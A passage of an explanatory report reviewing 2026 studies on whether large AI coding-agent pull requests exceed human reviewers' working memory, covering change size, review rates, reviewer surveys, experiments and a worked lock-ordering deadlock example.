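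### Newer agents and private companies

The models behind these agents have improved a great deal since 2025, so developers might now give them bigger jobs. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) offers some evidence from Claude Code pull requests in mid-2026. Among 54 developers who used both Claude Fable 5 and another model, pull requests with Fable 5 changed about 16 per cent more lines, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 9 per cent fewer to 48 per cent more. The median pull request changed 107 lines in one group and 114 in the other. The study had no human comparison group.

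Hua also looked at six model upgrades between February and September 2026. Compared with developers who did not switch, those who switched to the newer model showed little change in how many files they mentioned in their descriptions. The number of files mentioned is only a rough measure of scope, but there is no evidence here that each new model brings wider changes.

Many of these changes had no reviewer. In Hua's sample, 95 per cent of pull requests were merged by their own authors, and 90 per cent had no approval from another account. In Russo's 2025 data, about 40 per cent of agent pull requests received a review or comment from a person or bot other than the author. The agent changes that people review may therefore differ in size from agent changes in general.

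Private companies may be different again, since they can require a colleague's approval for every change. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. According to Hua, field studies like this one measure productivity mainly by the number of completed or merged pull requests, which doesn't measure their size. There appears to be no published comparison of the size of agent and human changes inside a company.

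### Comments about code outside the change

A small change can still require knowledge of distant code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (October 2026) gives a rough indication of how often this happens, based on 92,042 comments by human reviewers on agent pull requests opened between December 2024 and September 2026. A program looked up the file, function and class names in each comment and checked whether they belonged to existing code that the change had not touched. One reviewer wrote only "Use rootedParentOf util function", and the program traced the name to an unedited file.

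Such references appeared in 6.5 per cent of the comments. When the program looked up the same names in unrelated projects of similar size, about 1 per cent of comments matched by chance. In a check of 600 comments, about 82 per cent of the references the program reported on agent pull requests were real, but it found only about 59 per cent of the real ones. The true share may therefore be nearer 9 per cent (6.5 × 0.82 / 0.59), though this correction depends on a small number of missed references.

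Review comments referred to outside code more often in larger repositories. For each tenfold increase in code files, the odds of such a reference rose by a factor of about 1.4, for example from 5 to 7 per cent of comments. The factor was almost the same for human pull requests in the same repositories. The planned comparison found a slightly steeper rise for agents, but the difference largely disappeared when the study compared pull requests reviewed in the same repository and month. Project size seems to matter more here than whether an agent wrote the change.

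The percentage doesn't measure how often reviewers need outside code to find a defect. Most of the study's confirmed references directed the author to something, often a function to reuse or a file to update. A reviewer may also read several unedited files, find nothing wrong and leave no comment. A reviewer who approved the faulty `NCHNGE` line without opening the main routine would leave no comment about it either, so the count could miss the cases in which outside code mattered most.

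## Do large agent changes exceed what a reviewer can hold in mind?

Nobody has shown that they do. The claim that agent changes overload reviewers' memory rests on an argument like this:

1. A person can hold only a few chunks in mind at once.
2. To notice a delocalized defect, a reviewer must have all the evidence for it in mind together.
3. Large, scattered agent changes contain far more than a few chunks.
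4. Reviewers will therefore miss the delocalized defects in them.

Reviewers don't need to hold a whole change in mind to find a defect, because the evidence for one defect is usually a small part of the change. To catch the swapped arguments in the jEdit change, a reviewer only has to compare one call with one definition, whether the change has three parts or 300. Nobody holds a whole change in mind, whether a person or an agent wrote it. The file-operations change in the jEdit experiment had 15 parts, and reviewers still found about a third of its defects.

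Rahman and colleagues repeat the claim about working memory in their survey on file order, again without measuring anyone's memory. A sound argument would have to show that large agent changes contain more defects whose evidence is too much for a reviewer to hold in mind, and that reviewers can't get around this by looking things up.

Reviewers often reread a change and open definitions, tests and history outside the diff, which *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* describes as well-documented signs of cognitive load. These habits let people review changes too large to hold in working memory, but they take time, and the reviewer has to know what to look for.

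### A forty-file rename and a three-file edit

Suppose a developer renames the method `getUser` to `fetchUser` and edits one call in each of 40 files. With the edits spread evenly, the change entropy is log₂ 40, about 5.3 bits. The review is tedious, but the reviewer only has to remember that the old name becomes the new one, and can forget each file after checking it because the review never requires comparing two files. In a language like Java, the compiler reports any call to `getUser` that the developer missed.

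Suppose three files in an online shop's program each get two new lines that take locks. A lock lets one task use a piece of data while other tasks wait for that task to release the lock.

| Task | Locks first | Then locks |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Order | Stock |
| Restocking | Stock | Invoice |
| Refund | Invoice | Order |

If all three tasks run at once, checkout can hold the order while waiting for the stock, restocking can hold the stock while waiting for the invoice, and the refund can hold the invoice while waiting for the order. None of them can continue. The change has only six edited lines and an entropy of 1.6 bits, but any two of these files are safe together, so the reviewer has to combine all three to find the fault. Tests will rarely trigger it because it depends on exact timing.

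Three ordered pairs may be about as much as a person can hold in mind, with little room left to compare them. But a reviewer who writes the pairs down can follow them from order to stock to invoice and back to order. If the project requires tasks to lock the order first, then the stock, then the invoice, the reviewer can check each file separately, and only the refund breaks the rule. The difficulty of a check depends on how many facts the reviewer must consider together and whether they must rely on memory for them.

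Developers' answers fit this example. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, 78 per cent of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Respondents rated how likely they were to accept various changes without further explanation if the automated checks had passed. For low-risk cleanup, 74 per cent were likely to accept an AI's change and 86 per cent a human's. For changes to concurrency (code in which several tasks run at once), the figures were 11 and 12 per cent. In these two cases, the kind of change mattered far more than whether a human or an AI wrote it. Authorship mattered most for restructuring that supposedly left behaviour unchanged, which 52 per cent were likely to accept from a human and 20 per cent from an AI.

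The respondents were probably judging risk as well as difficulty, so their answers don't measure memory load. One also disagreed that mechanical changes are easy, and had stopped reviewing broad generated refactorings in one pass because the effort rises quickly with the number of files. That could be true even if the reviewer only has to remember one rule, since many easy checks still take time and attention.

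### Lost reasons and unfamiliar code

A colleague who wrote the faulty `NCHNGE` line could explain why restoring a record should count as a change, or realise that it shouldn't. When an agent writes the line, the person who submits it may never have thought about what should count as a change.

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) studied such problems at a large multinational software company. They interviewed 24 developers, most of them recruited for their heavy review load, and then surveyed 2,590 developers in July and August 2026. About 9 per cent of the people they emailed responded. Only some respondents saw each question about what had changed since AI-assisted coding began, so those answers come from roughly 240 to 320 people.

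Of these, 49 per cent said authors were now more often unable to explain or justify a change, and 26 per cent said less often. But 47 per cent said descriptions lacked necessary context less often, and 20 per cent said more often. There was no clear change in how often reviewers lacked the author's reasoning when they needed it. Authors may understand their changes less well while providing more written explanation, which reviewers can at least consult.

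A reviewer who was never given the reason for a change lacks information, which is a different problem from memory overload. The missing reason could still add to the load if the reviewer has to keep several possible purposes in mind while reading.

Familiarity matters more directly, since people form chunks from code they know. If agents write most of a system and reviewers only skim it, fewer people will know it well enough to form chunks. One of Newman's interviewees said that people no longer had time to learn the code as they reviewed it. In the survey, 43 per cent agreed that review had become less valuable for maintaining their understanding of the code and 38 per cent disagreed, but the difference was not significant. No one seems to have tested whether reviewers form fewer chunks from agent code.

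Reviewers might read agent code less closely when it looks polished and conventional, according to a theory proposed in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026). A reviewer might recognise a standard pattern and miss the one detail that departs from it, like the experienced programmer who assumed that the zero in `IREC` had its usual meaning. That mistake can happen even when the reviewer has little else to remember. The researchers developed the theory from 3,100 web articles and Reddit threads, using a language model to label the passages and working out the causal links by hand. They haven't tested it.

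### More work and more tired reviewers

Reviewers do report more work. In the review-cost survey by Rahman and colleagues, 78 per cent said that more pull requests had needed review since AI-written ones became common. In Newman's survey, 56 per cent said it had become harder to keep up and 22 per cent said easier. Sixty per cent also said they saw overly large changes more often than before, and 13 per cent said less often. This is compatible with the public records in which typical agent and human changes were about the same size. The survey covers one company a year later, and if the number of changes doubles, reviewers will see twice as many large ones even if the average size stays the same.

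Respondents also reported strain, with 56 per cent agreeing that review left them more mentally drained than before and 24 per cent disagreeing. Forty-seven per cent said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, while 19 per cent said they did so less often. Time pressure could explain some of this, since 42 per cent also felt more pressure to review faster. The number of reviews could too, because twenty small reviews can exhaust someone even if none requires holding much in mind. Newman and colleagues did not test memory or count missed defects.

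The theory by Agarwal and colleagues also explains missed defects without relying on a memory limit. In the theory, reviewers read less thoroughly when more code is waiting for review (a higher "review load"), partly because they lose motivation. None of the theory's 17 numbered propositions mentions working memory.

Some defects get through because nobody reads the code. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61 per cent of 33,596 agent pull requests on GitHub had no review at all. But in repositories that had both agent and human pull requests in the data, 71 per cent of the agent pull requests and 65 per cent of the human ones received a review, though often only from an AI. The published counts add up to at least one human reviewer on about 30 per cent of the agent pull requests and 31 per cent of the human ones.

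However, about a quarter of people's comments on agent pull requests in these repositories were instructions to an AI agent, compared with less than 2 per cent on human pull requests. The remaining comments included remarks as brief as "lgtm" (looks good to me), so even these counts don't measure how carefully anyone read the code.

In a different set of GitHub projects, Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent pull requests without any human review fell from over 50 per cent in mid-2025 to about 14 per cent in early 2026, roughly the same as for human pull requests. But in 40 per cent of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent. Agent changes seem to get more independent review than human ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less otherwise.

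*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports on review comments at 224 organizations with AI projects. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 per cent of the early-2024 level for pull requests that used AI and 46 per cent for the others. Since both fell, a general shortage of reviewing time seems at least as plausible an explanation as anything particular to agent code.

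### Experiments with reviewers

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have measured how many delocalized defects people find when they review large agent changes, or how much the review loads their memory. The closest experiments tested how people react when they believe AI wrote the code.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) reports an eye-tracking study in which 32 practitioners reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as written by a language model. Participants spent up to 60 per cent longer looking at a passage when it had the label. The length of their eye movements hardly changed, which the researchers take as a sign that people were equally thorough. Since the code was the same, the extra time may reflect caution. Each file was self-contained,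 so participants had no other files to remember.

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed four short pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. Telling reviewers that the code's author had used AI had no detectable effect on their ratings of the code or the number of comments they wrote. Some may have overlooked the notice, which was in the commit message. The researchers didn't score how many of the bugs reviewers found.

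Two other experiments come closer to measuring performance or load. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an experiment by Singh and others in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision to a piece of code. More complex code made them more likely to accept incorrect revisions, while labelling the author as human or AI had no clear effect. This supports looking at the code instead of its author, but the participants judged individual revisions, not scattered changes. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Tang and others in which knowing that a model had written the code changed people's cognitive workload while they checked it.

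Later bugs are a rough measure of whether reviewers miss more defects in agent changes than in human ones. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues traced bugs back to the merged pull requests that introduced them, and found that agent and human pull requests differed significantly in only one of four quarters. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company that told its developers to double their output. After an AI-labelled pull request, its author was more likely to submit a bug fix within a week, but also more likely to submit a new feature. The increase in fixes exceeded the increase in features by only 0.3 percentage points (p = 0.78), so these developers seem to have been busier in general.

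Neither result rules out memory overload. Reviewers could miss a larger share of the defects in agent changes without more bugs appearing later if the code had fewer defects before review. At that company, AI review had also largely replaced human review, so the result is weak evidence of how much people can remember.

### Checks that need less memory

A test can make the comparison for the reviewer. One that moves a column by more than one place would expose the swapped arguments in the jEdit change, and the reviewer would only have to judge whether the test is right. But an agent that misunderstands the code may build the same mistake into the test.

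Reviewers seem to trust tests less when an AI wrote the code. *Plausible Is Not Enough*, which apparently draws on the same 239 practitioners as the review-cost survey, found that 55 per cent accepted reasoning through critical cases themselves as enough evidence to approve an AI-written change, compared with 28.5 per cent for a human-written one. They also relied less on test coverage for AI-written changes. This may be sensible, but it means reviewers do more of the checking in their heads.

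AI reviewers can take over some of that checking. In Newman's survey, 82 per cent of respondents had used AI for review, and among those asked about its effects, 78 per cent said it had improved the quality of their reviews. But 54 per cent said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time. People who used AI for review did not find it easier to keep up with the volume, perhaps because those with the most to review were more likely to use it. These are opinions from the summer of 2026, and the models have improved since.

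Teams can also ask agents for smaller changes. *Pomona* (Williams, Evripiotis and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool at Bloomberg that looks for small code quality problems and submits a pull request for each. The first team to use it set itself a goal of one pull request a day, and a team member started each one by hand. Over 55 working days, the tool produced 39 pull requests with a median of 37 changed lines in four files. The team merged 32 of them, 25 without comments, and the median pull request closed after two hours and 14 minutes.

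The tool often exceeded its target of about ten lines, but the team merged more than half of the nine pull requests with over 100 lines on the same working day. The larger ones typically applied one style rule throughout a file or folder, much like the rename. The team later raised the limit to 100 lines and had a program enforce it. Small, repetitive agent changes can therefore be quick to approve, but these results don't show that reviewers would have caught a serious defect, since the tool chose tasks that were easy to review and the researchers planted no defects.

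Small changes can also hide a delocalized defect. If an agent submitted the three locking edits as separate pull requests on different days, each would change only two lines, and the first two pull requests would be safe. To find the fault in the third, the reviewer would have to remember the earlier two or know to look them up, because neither would be in the diff.
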